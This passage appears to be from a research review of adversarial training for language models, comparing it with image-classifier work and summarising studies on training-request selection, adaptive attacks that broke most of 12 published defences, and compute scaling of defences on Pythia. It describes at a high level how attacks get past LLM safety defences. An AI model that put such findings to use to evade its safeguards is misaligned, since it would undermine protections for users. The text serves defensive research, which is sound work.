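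*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice of harmful requests used in training matters, as well as the perturbation. It used another language model to generate 1,000 candidate requests for each harmful behaviour, then trained models on different selections of them. The comparison adjusted for how often each model complied with requests, so a model could not score better just by refusing more.

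| Training requests per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| The 16 least likely to produce the harmful answer | 39% |
| The single most likely | 46% |
| The 16 most likely | 78% |

Sixteen weak requests helped less than one effective request, so more data alone does not explain the gain. The scaling laws for images lead to a similar conclusion about low-quality pictures, although quality there means how closely a picture resembles real ones rather than its ability to cause an error.

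### Stronger tests of language-model defences

Re-evaluations in 2025 showed that many robustness claims about language models were too high, as AutoAttack had shown for image classifiers in 2020. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counted a defence as broken on a request if at least one of several attacks succeeded. By this measure, earlier defences were broken on more than 50% of requests, and the paper's own method, which trains on both text changes and embedding perturbations, was broken on fewer than 20%.

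However, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* reports that MixAT generalises poorly to an attack that fills in natural-sounding requests. It attributes this to training perturbations that are specific to one model and do not resemble ordinary text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested a wider range of defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. This shows that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The result does not measure the effect of adversarial training alone, because the defences included filters and prompting methods as well as trained models.

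*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that extra compute helped both attackers and defenders, but it helped attackers more at every model size tested. The trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if much larger models were adversarially trained.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute it takes to defend models of different sizes, using Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. The training attack changed the input text itself, and its search iterations rose from 8 to 64 during training. All 16 runs met the target, which was an attack success rate of at most 10% under a 128-iteration attack, with accuracy on unattacked inputs within 2 points of its starting value. The compute needed grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.6, and estimates of this exponent ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 when one size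 was left out. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much compute for its defence, but ten times as much for its original training.

However, the number of training rounds also fell with model size, from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, so the attack grew stronger much more abruptly for large models. A fixed schedule might give a different exponent.

### Which image findings have a counterpart

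The best-tested parallel between image and language models is that training on weak attacks gives weak robustness. When the Pythia models were trained on a simpler attack that tries random tokens, no checkpoint of any size reached the 10% target. Similarly, image models trained only on noise fail at large perturbation budgets. Experiments in both fields also support the value of good training data and the need to combine several attacks in testing.

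There is much less evidence on the number of attack steps. FreeLB's steps affected ordinary accuracy, and the Pythia experiment raised the strength of its attack during every run instead of comparing fixed strengths. There appears to be no language-model equivalent of the CIFAR-10 results for one, two and ten steps, which used several budgets and seeds and one strong test. Researchers therefore don't yet know whether latent adversarial training needs all 16 of its steps.

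Among language-model methods, FreeLB, SMART and R3F are the main counterparts to random starts and smoothness penalties. Their main results concern accuracy on ordinary text, so they are not evidence that N-FGSM's noise or a TRADES-style penalty would help a chat model resist harmful requests.

The largest research gap is catastrophic overfitting, which nobody seems to have studied systematically in language models. The usual warning sign would also be harder to interpret there. If a model resists embedding perturbations but fails against text attacks, its gradients may be misleading, or the text may lie outside the region it trained on. Running a stronger attack within the same embedding budget would help distinguish these two explanations.
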